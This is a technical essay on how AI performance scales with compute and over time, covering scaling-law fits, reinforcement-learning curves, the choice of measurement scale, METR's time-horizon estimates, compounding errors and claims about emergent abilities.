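- Leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary changed the recommended model size, and the difference grew with scale.

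The survey also describes an experiment in which Porian and colleagues reproduced both Kaplan's advice and Hoffmann's by changing the learning-rate schedule, the way they counted parameters and a few other training settings. Two careful teams had given opposite advice because of details that many papers don't report.

These refits concern the constants, above all the best split between model size and data. They all assume some kind of power law, so they can't show whether another type of curve would fit better. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares a power law with an exponential, using small models trained on an artificial task, predicting random walks on a network. Neither the walks nor the network contains a power law, but the models' loss still followed one. The best exponential's average squared error was nearly 7 times that of the power law when model size varied, and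 24 times when the amount of data varied. This rules out an exponential approach to the floor in that experiment, though the paper doesn't test a logarithm. It also shows that a power law in the loss needn't come from a power law in the data.

### Reinforcement learning

The experiments above cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Experiments on reinforcement learning usually measure the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%.

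Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how that share grows with compute. They trained mainly on mathematics problems and tested the models on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. Their formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a logistic curve.

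The formula approximates several of the simpler shapes at different amounts of compute. Far below C_mid, the gain is close to a power law with exponent B. Around C_mid, the gain is almost linear in the logarithm of compute, so returns look logarithmic. Far above C_mid, R is close to A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, so the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law.

Khatri and colleagues give three reasons for preferring this sigmoid to the power law A − D/C^B. First, sigmoids predicted bounded scores better in both earlier work and their own. Second, the power law falls without limit at low compute, so analysts have to discard early observations, and one of the main fits had only about 75 observations in total. Third, the sigmoid's predicted ceiling is more stable when the fit starts at a different point. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Using data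 up to 50,000 hours, the sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 0.645 whether the fit started at 1,500 or 5,000 hours, while the power law predicted 1.0 with the earlier start and 0.74 with the later one.

The power law probably failed because its curve always flattens on a logarithmic compute axis, while the middle of the S-curve is nearly straight on that axis. A power law can match a nearly straight stretch only with a small exponent and a ceiling far above the data. It did give the right ceiling when fitted only between 30,000 and 60,000 hours, where the S-curve was already flattening.

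The successful forecast covered only a doubling of compute, from 50,000 to 100,000 hours, and a somewhat larger increase for a second, bigger model. The observations also came from successive stages of the same run instead of separate models, so their errors are probably correlated.

The ceiling, A, depends on the training setup. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, and the bigger model beat the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A flattening curve therefore shows that one setup is nearing its limit, but doesn't establish that reinforcement learning in general is.

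*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the sigmoid with a plain logarithm, which other developers have used to describe their results. The researchers fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithm. The run that added coding problems levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the logarithm increasingly overestimated its scores.

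The two runs started from the same model and used the same algorithm, but changing the training problems reversed which curve predicted better, so neither can be the general law of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of how training shifts a system between reasoning strategies, that both formulas must fit well over a limited range, with an error that grows with the square of the range. A good fit to the observed data is therefore little reason to choose either formula. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning, and for averages than for single benchmarks.

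### Compute spent on answering

Developers can also spend compute when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Repeated attempts are the easier case to analyse. Suppose attempts vary in quality and a perfect judge picks the best of k. Let M(t) be the average of e^(t × quality) for one attempt. The average of e^(t × best quality) can't exceed kM(t), because the largest of k positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms gives

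average best quality ≤ (ln k + ln M(t))/t

for any positive t. The gain is at most logarithmic in the number of attempts, whenever M(t) is finite for some positive t. If quality follows a normal distribution, the bound is even lower: the best attempt is on average at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the mean. That is 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 attempts and 5.3 for a million. The result doesn't cover distributions in which extremely good attempts are relatively common, or a model that builds on its earlier attempts.

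Cheng and colleagues found that on BoxNet, a planning task, the original model solved 3.8% of problems in one attempt and 34.0% at least once in 1,024 attempts. Going from one attempt to 1,024 takes ten doublings, so each doubling added about three percentage points on average, though two measurements can't show whether the gains were even. If every problem had the same 3.8% chance of success, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so most of the failures must come from problems on which the model hardly ever succeeds.

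Reinforcement learning raised the BoxNet figures to 9.9% and 51.0%. In mathematics, it more often raised the score for one attempt and lowered the score for 1,024. Training had concentrated the model on fewer strategies, including ones that worked more often, and made it less likely to use rare ones that some problems required. The gain from using more compute to answer therefore depends on how the developer used the training compute, and the gains from the two can't simply be added. Counting a problem as solved after one success in 1,024 attempts also assumes that something can recognise the correct answer, which is realistic for code with tests but not for most writing.

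### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord uses curves like these to argue that AI scales badly. In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, he defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Under Kaplan's law, accuracy then grows as the 0.05th power of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the compute it requires grows as a power of its size, but they rarely mean powers above 3.

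Ord makes the same point about OpenAI's o1 charts, which plot compute on a logarithmic axis. If each step on that axis multiplies compute by ten, the last step adds 90% of the compute used at the end of the chart but improves performance no more than the first. He compares this with brute force, in which a program tries every possible solution in turn.

He thinks Chinchilla shows worse returns, because its curve of loss against compute flattens even on logarithmic axes, so the required compute grows faster than any fixed power of accuracy. This is true of the total loss, but a floor on the loss produces exactly this flattening. The refitted formula still gives a power law for the part of the loss above the floor. The required compute grows as roughly the 5.6th power of the improvement, which is still a poor return but much better than the 20th power would give.

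Ord's arithmetic is correct, and a scaling law can be smooth whether its returns are good or poor. The dispute is over how much gains on the vertical axis matter.

Small falls in loss may still bring valuable abilities. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before and that people noticed a clear leap each time. By Kaplan's law, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%. The refitted formula puts Chinchilla's loss just 1.3% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla's exam score was more than seven points higher. This is a single comparison, and the formula's losses are estimates, but it suggests that a percentage change in loss greatly understates the change in what a model can do.

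Returns to compute may look poor partly because loss is a per-token average. It is minus the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Training Chinchilla with ten times the compute would lower its loss by about 0.05, or 2.7%. The same improvement makes the model assign about 200 times the probability to a typical passage of 100 tokens. Returns therefore look poor or excellent depending on the output scale, and neither scale measures usefulness.

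A second reply is that the compute needed for a given result falls over time. Ord puts growth in developers' compute at fourfold a year. With the threefold annual saving from better algorithms, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so a millionfold increase takes between five and six years, instead of ten from compute alone. Ord answers that better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every level of quality but don't change how steeply it rises from one level to the next. This assumes that future algorithms will have the same effect. Li and colleagues mention studies of how the quality of training data affects the exponents as well as the constants, and Ord accepts that someone may discover a method that scales much better.

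The most important reply, which Ord raises in the original essay, is that financial returns could rise much faster than any technical score. The growth-rate rule shows how much faster they would have to rise for a model's value to grow in proportion to its compute. Value would have to double whenever compute doubles, which means doubling with every 3.4% fall in loss under Kaplan's law, or every 0.9% fall under the refitted formula at Chinchilla's scale. Scaling experiments don't measure value, so they can't show whether it responds this strongly.

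In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ben West asked Ord about charts from OpenAI in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. If compute caused the revenue, value would be almost exactly proportional to compute. Ord thought an exponent so close to 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, given changes in competition, pricing and the kind of compute involved. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he didn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. His objection is sound, since you can't tell from two steadily growing series which one drives the other. But it doesn't show that the true return is low, only that it is unknown.

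Ord also clarified there in February 2026 that he is neutral on whether the official scaling laws for pretraining will continue to hold. He claims that adding chips is becoming a less effective way to gain practically useful abilities in pretraining, and that the same will soon be true in reinforcement learning and answering compute. New ways of using compute might take over, in which case the long-run trend would be a series of S-curves, as he says of Moore's law. He doesn't expect companies to stop scaling, but he expects the boost that scaling gives to AI progress to roughly halve, because nobody can count on a new method arriving in time.

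He thought compute for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that developers could afford perhaps another tenfold after that. He therefore expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He also warned that benchmarks might not show the full slowdown, because reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that a program can check. Scores on benchmarks that don't account for cost will also keep rising as long as developers spend more on each answer.

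## How the choice of performance scale changes the curve

Controlled experiments fix the amount of compute on the horizontal axis, but researchers still have to choose a scale for the vertical axis. A different scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line for the same AI systems.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has units of equal size, like degrees Celsius, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, like minutes or kilograms, so one value can be twice another. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

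| Scale | Example | Rescaling that loses nothing | Claims that survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any monotone transformation | One system is better than another |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Progress is linear, speeding up or slowing down |
| Ratio | Minutes | Multiplying by a positive constant | Doubling times, growth rates and elasticities |

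Exponential growth means constant ratios, so it requires a ratio scale. Suppose an output goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. If the scale's zero point is arbitrary, adding 10 to every value gives equally valid scores of 11, 12, 14 and 18. Annual growth is now 9%, 17% and 29%, which looks superexponential. The yearly gains still double, so an interval scale can show that gains are growing exponentially, but the output itself has no meaningful doubling time on that scale.

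An ordinal scale can be transformed in far more ways, because only the order of its values matters. Taking base-2 logarithms of the yearly values 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line. Raising 2 to the power of each original value gives 2, 4, 16 and 256, which grows much faster than an exponential. All these versions put the four years in the same order, so ordinal data can't be used to choose between them.

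A measure can have a ratio scale without measuring the underlying ability on one. A score of 20% on a mathematics test means twice as many correct answers as a score of 10%, but not twice the mathematical ability.

### The formulas behind time horizons and capability scores

METR's model gives the probability p that an AI system completes a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

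Length t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With natural logarithms, an equivalent formula is

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, the odds of success are h to t. A system with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a four-hour task.

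The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per AI model, uses a similar formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability C to a benchmark's difficulty D and slope α:

benchmark score = σ(α(C − D))

Capability replaces the log horizon, and difficulty replaces log task length. The paper assumes that a score rises roughly linearly with capability unless the benchmark is much too easy or too hard, and the sigmoid σ smooths the two ends. It uses a single number for capability for simplicity, while acknowledging that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

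METR measures task length by timing or estimating human work, so its scale has a true zero and a unit that doesn't depend on AI scores. The ECI estimates difficulty from the AI scores themselves, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its zero and unit arbitrary. Its predictions stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Saying that a model's ECI has doubled is therefore meaningless.

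Even the equal spacing of ECI points is a convention. If A is e^C and B is e^D, the formula becomes

benchmark score = A^α/(A^α + B^α)

This version makes the same predictions, but A grows exponentially whenever C grows linearly. No benchmark result can show whether A or C is the true capability.

Chess has the same two scales. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's Bradley–Terry strength, adjusted to give convenient numbers. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning, so a player with twice an opponent's strength has odds of 2 to 1. In a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Ord argues that strength is the natural scale and that linear progress in Elo is "really exponential progress in the raw quantity".

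### Why a steady rise in scores is an exponential in hours

A test's average score tracks the logarithm of the horizon if its task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Let a be the shortest length and b the longest. Averaging METR's formula over all the tasks gives an expected score of

S = [ln(1 + (h/a)^β) − ln(1 + (h/b)^β)]/(β ln(b/a))

When h is far above a and far below b, the first logarithm is close to β ln(h/a) and the second is close to zero. The score is then approximately

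S ≈ ln(h/a)/ln(b/a)

Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds the same number of points. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so the formula predicts about 7.5 percentage points per doubling. Gregory Lewis, who published a critique of AI capability scales in 2026, found about 6 points per doubling in METR's data.

The table shows one imaginary series of AI systems whose horizon doubles every six months, with β equal to 1. The mixed test contains tasks that take from about 4 minutes to 1,024 hours.

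| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | Exponential |
| Base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Linear |
| Score on the mixed test | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | Linear |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% | Levelling off |
| Success on 64-hour tasks | 1.5% | 5.9% | 20% | 50% | Accelerating |

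The formula contains no release dates, so it does not guarantee an exponential trend. If scores on the mixed test had risen by less each year, the horizon would have grown more slowly than an exponential. The exponential trend is therefore a finding about AI systems, but it would look linear if plotted in scores instead of hours.

Hours have one advantage over raw scores. A test with more long tasks would give every system a lower score, but if METR's formula is right, each system's time horizon would stay the same.

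### Lewis's argument against reading capability from the chart

Lewis argues that no existing measure puts AI capability on an interval scale. Two links connect a test score to capability. The score has to track the trait the test measures, and that trait has to track what people care about. When these links are loose, a higher score still suggests greater ability, but the difference between two scores is a poor measure of the difference in ability. For example, sprinting speed is measured on a true ratio scale and helps footballers, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

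In the ECI, the sigmoid determines the size of every gap in capability. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis doubts that every benchmark follows this same curve apart from shifts and stretches, and without that assumption the data can only rank models. He accepts that another plausible curve would give much the same broad ECI trend. He is more concerned that developers keep designing new benchmarks to separate the latest models, which could distort the scale as it grows.

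Minutes have a true zero, so his objection to the time horizon is different. He suggests that the time a human needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. In studies of human test-takers, completion times are usually roughly lognormal, and differences in ability multiply the time needed. If each equal step in difficulty also multiplies human working time, an AI system that masters harder tasks at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential would then reflect how much longer humans take on harder tasks.

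His main example compares two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability is linear in the horizon, this single step is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with 12.5 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 if GPT-2's horizon was 3 seconds.

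The exact numbers are uncertain. In a 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on its original paper, put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But Lewis's point doesn't depend on these two models, because every doubling adds as much as the entire earlier total. This is also true of transistor counts, and few people would find it absurd there. His example is persuasive only because a new version of Claude plainly isn't a bigger advance than everything before it. That is a good reason not to equate hours with capability in the everyday sense, but it isn't evidence against exponential growth in the horizon.

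### The case for counting in hours and money

People may care less about abstract capability than about how much work AI systems can do. Employers often pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can complete a ten-hour task may be worth far more than one limited to one-hour tasks, even if the two differ little on a difficulty scale. On this view, progress should be measured in hours, and a logarithmic scale hides the growth that people care about.

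Ratios of horizons also have a direct meaning, because when β is 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on a task of any length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a mechanism that would produce this pattern, in which the AI system and the task each draw a set of random numbers and the system succeeds if it has the highest one. If the system draws m numbers and the task draws n, the system's chance of success is m/(m + n), because every number is equally likely to be the highest. If n is proportional to task length, METR's formula follows with β equal to 1. The fitted values of β for 14 AI systems ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, which is close enough to 1 for the analogy to be useful.

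Doubling the odds of success still doesn't double the value of an AI system. Kwa writes in a note for METR that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes people longer. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In one benchmark of paid software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with an AI model's success rate.

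Early evidence on productivity also fits poorly with the idea that value is proportional to the horizon. The horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, according to Lewis's summary, which notes many caveats, the effect measured in METR's studies of software developers went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%. But companies may take time to use new systems well, so measured productivity can lag behind what those systems could do.

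Value could still grow exponentially if it rose only as the square root of the horizon, but not if it rose with its logarithm. The horizon data don't include measurements of value, so they can't show which relationship holds. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because they at least track something people care about directly.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log task length with a flexible curve f that can rise at different speeds:

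log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI system has its own ability, α, but all share the same slope β and curve f. The curve is a monotone spline, made of smoothly joined pieces that can flatten but never fall. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, lets related tasks have similar difficulties, and accounts for agreement between repeated runs.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally difficult for AI, even though the longest take humans 15 times as long as the shortest. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a system's ability improves steadily, its horizon will rise quickly through the flat part of the curve and will seem to accelerate.

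To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted results for each group from a fit to the other four. Their baseline was a version of METR's formula that uses one slope for all AI systems, which had scored better than METR's original fit on 11 of 12 measures. Both new models scored better than this baseline on all 12.

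The 12 measures combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting tasks, so they are not 12 independent tests. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch matters more for the history of the trend than for current estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of the horizon always represent equal progress. They call the exponential growth itself entirely empirical, because no release dates enter their models, and write that "we do not challenge it here".

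One of their results also supports Lewis's reading of the chart. They rescaled the abilities α from their second model, changing only the zero and unit, and the rescaled values matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which allow for the flat stretch, matched METR's less well. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on a log-odds scale than of time horizons, and on that ability scale its straight line means linear progress.

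Future tasks could bring more flat or steep stretches. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks lasting weeks must follow the same line. An extrapolation to a one-month horizon assumes they do.

### How small errors compound

A long task can make a tiny improvement look enormous. If an AI system completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and can't recover from an error, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is

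n = ln s/ln p

At 99% success per step, a 50% chance covers ln 0.5/ln 0.99, or 69 steps. At 99.9%, it covers 693.

| Success per step | Steps with a 50% chance | Steps with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, n is close to 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A benchmark of single steps would show gains of 9, 0.9 and 0.09 percentage points from one row of the table to the next. Progress would appear to be stalling, even though the horizon increases tenfold each time.

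*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that a horizon can keep doubling while gains in accuracy per step shrink, and argues that short benchmarks can therefore hide progress. If a horizon grows from one step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the required accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

Each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate, so compounding alone doesn't make compute more productive. If errors fell as slowly as the loss in Kaplan's scaling law, halving them would take a million times the compute. If they fell in inverse proportion to the square root of compute, it would take four times the compute. In both cases the horizon is a power law of compute, and the shape of the returns depends on how quickly errors fall, which the compounding formula doesn't determine.

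To measure performance on long tasks directly, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave AI models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models got through more turns, and the gains didn't appear to diminish with size, but the researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

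In a further test, models that reason before answering received many words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If steps were independent, that would mean about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference too small to show up on almost any benchmark. The task is artificial, so success on it doesn't guarantee success on long real-world tasks.

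### Testing the assumption of independent steps

The continuous version of the same model gives each AI system a half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is both the half-life and the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Two days' work is therefore more than twice as hard as one, because a system with a 50% chance of completing each day has only a 25% chance of completing both.

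If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three. Ord presented this half-life model as a simple starting point that better data might overturn.

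He changed his mind in 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

p = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

In this formula, called a Weibull curve, the failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. He concludes that AI systems become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

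The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect at high reliability. For a system with a five-hour horizon, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 16 seconds. Ord regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain because METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. According to Kwa's note for METR, measuring horizons at this level would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

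A value of k below 1 doesn't prove that the failure rate falls within a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them can produce the same pattern, as it does with students who learn at different rates. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could produce exactly METR's curve when β is at or below 1. We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart from the curve alone, however much data it includes.

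Repeated runs of the same task show that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for a given system. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If runs were independent and all tasks of the same length had the same chance of success, the figure would be about 60%.

Zhao uses this agreement between runs to test whether the failure rate stays constant within each task. If it does, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the failure rate falls during a task, the single task with the matching success rate is longer than two hours, and if the failure rate rises, that task is shorter. For the typical AI system in METR's newer data, the matching task was about 1.6 hours long. No system's 95% interval lay entirely above two hours, so the data provide no evidence of a falling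 failure rate.

Evidence for a rising rate is weaker. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the interval lay entirely below two hours for all five leading systems in METR's older data. But it did so for none of the ten leading systems in the newer data when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers. The test also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code, although Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

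In controlled experiments with the running-total task, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the steps were not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. With a completely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more often the models made new ones. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The failure rate within a task therefore depends on how a model works, so a result for one generation may not hold for the next.

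None of this undermines the exponential trend in the 50% horizon. If β or k stays the same while models improve, horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, whether or not the steps are independent. Ord reports that k changed little over the years. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same doubling time as the 50% horizon. That fits this pattern but isn't independent evidence, because METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

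### Sudden jumps in ability

An earlier dispute over scales concerned abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which language models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. They listed 137 of these tasks, according to *Emergence* (2025).

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer contains ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. As accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. A small test would show no correct answers at first and then a sudden rise. When the three researchers gave credit for partial success or used larger tests, many of the jumps were replaced by smooth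 improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the three also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks.

Later work found jumps that a change of scoring didn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two sets of multiple-choice exams. It recorded the share of correct answers, the probability that each model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of those probabilities. All three improved markedly only after the loss fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the variety of words a model produces, change abruptly at the same point in training.

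A monotone transformation can change how steep a rise is, but it can't turn a flat stretch into a rise. If the probability of the correct option stays at chance level and then begins to climb, rescaling it won't remove the threshold. Only a different measure, such as accuracy per token in the ten-token example, can reveal progress the first one missed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explained many of the reported jumps, but each remaining case needs its own test with a measure fine enough to detect early progress.

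## AI task horizons and capability scores over time

METR's record of time horizons begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019. Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits to the time horizons of models up to March 2025. METR's web page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

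A short calculation rules out the straight line. GPT-2 could manage tasks of a few seconds, and six years later Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage tasks of 56 minutes. A straight line between the two reaches 38 minutes in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, but METR's estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes.

The evidence against the hyperbola is weaker because a hyperbola differs most from an exponential at the end of the record. The comparison stopped in March 2025, before most of the recent fast growth.

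METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because fits to early data can give very different ceilings. This instability is a good reason to distrust any estimated ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

### Doubling times from 207 days to 89

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks and estimates. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-estimated 14 models, none from before 2023. The doubling time depends on the tasks and starting year an analyst picks.

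| Data | Models from | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4-fold |
| Old tasks, models to late 2025 | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| New tasks, old estimates for pre-2023 models | 2019 | 196 days | not given | 3.6-fold |
| Old tasks | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| New tasks | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
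| Old tasks | 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10-fold |
| New tasks | 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17-fold |

The starting year has the larger effect on the estimated doubling time. On the old tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the estimate from 196 days to 109. If growth had been exponential at a constant rate, the two estimates would differ only because of noise.

The new tasks shorten the doubling time further because they lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. GPT-5 was released 640 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and its estimated horizon was 16 times as long on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. That implies a doubling time of 159 days on the old tasks and 109 days on the new ones.

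METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It notes that the new doubling time for models since 2023, 131 days, lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks, so the shift is larger than its falling inside the interval suggests.

### Where the measurements run out

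On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated horizons. When fitting each model's success curve, it had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% at too long a task length. METR found that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had made weak models' horizons too short, so it also made the trend slightly too steep. The doubling times in the table predate the correction.

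A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. For the strongest models, other reasonable choices matter more. METR tried several on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
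| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical, because counting the model's few failures on easy tasks as successes shortens its horizon. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

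Task lengths are uncertain too. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and staff estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this relies on extrapolation, and METR warns against taking the corrected values literally.

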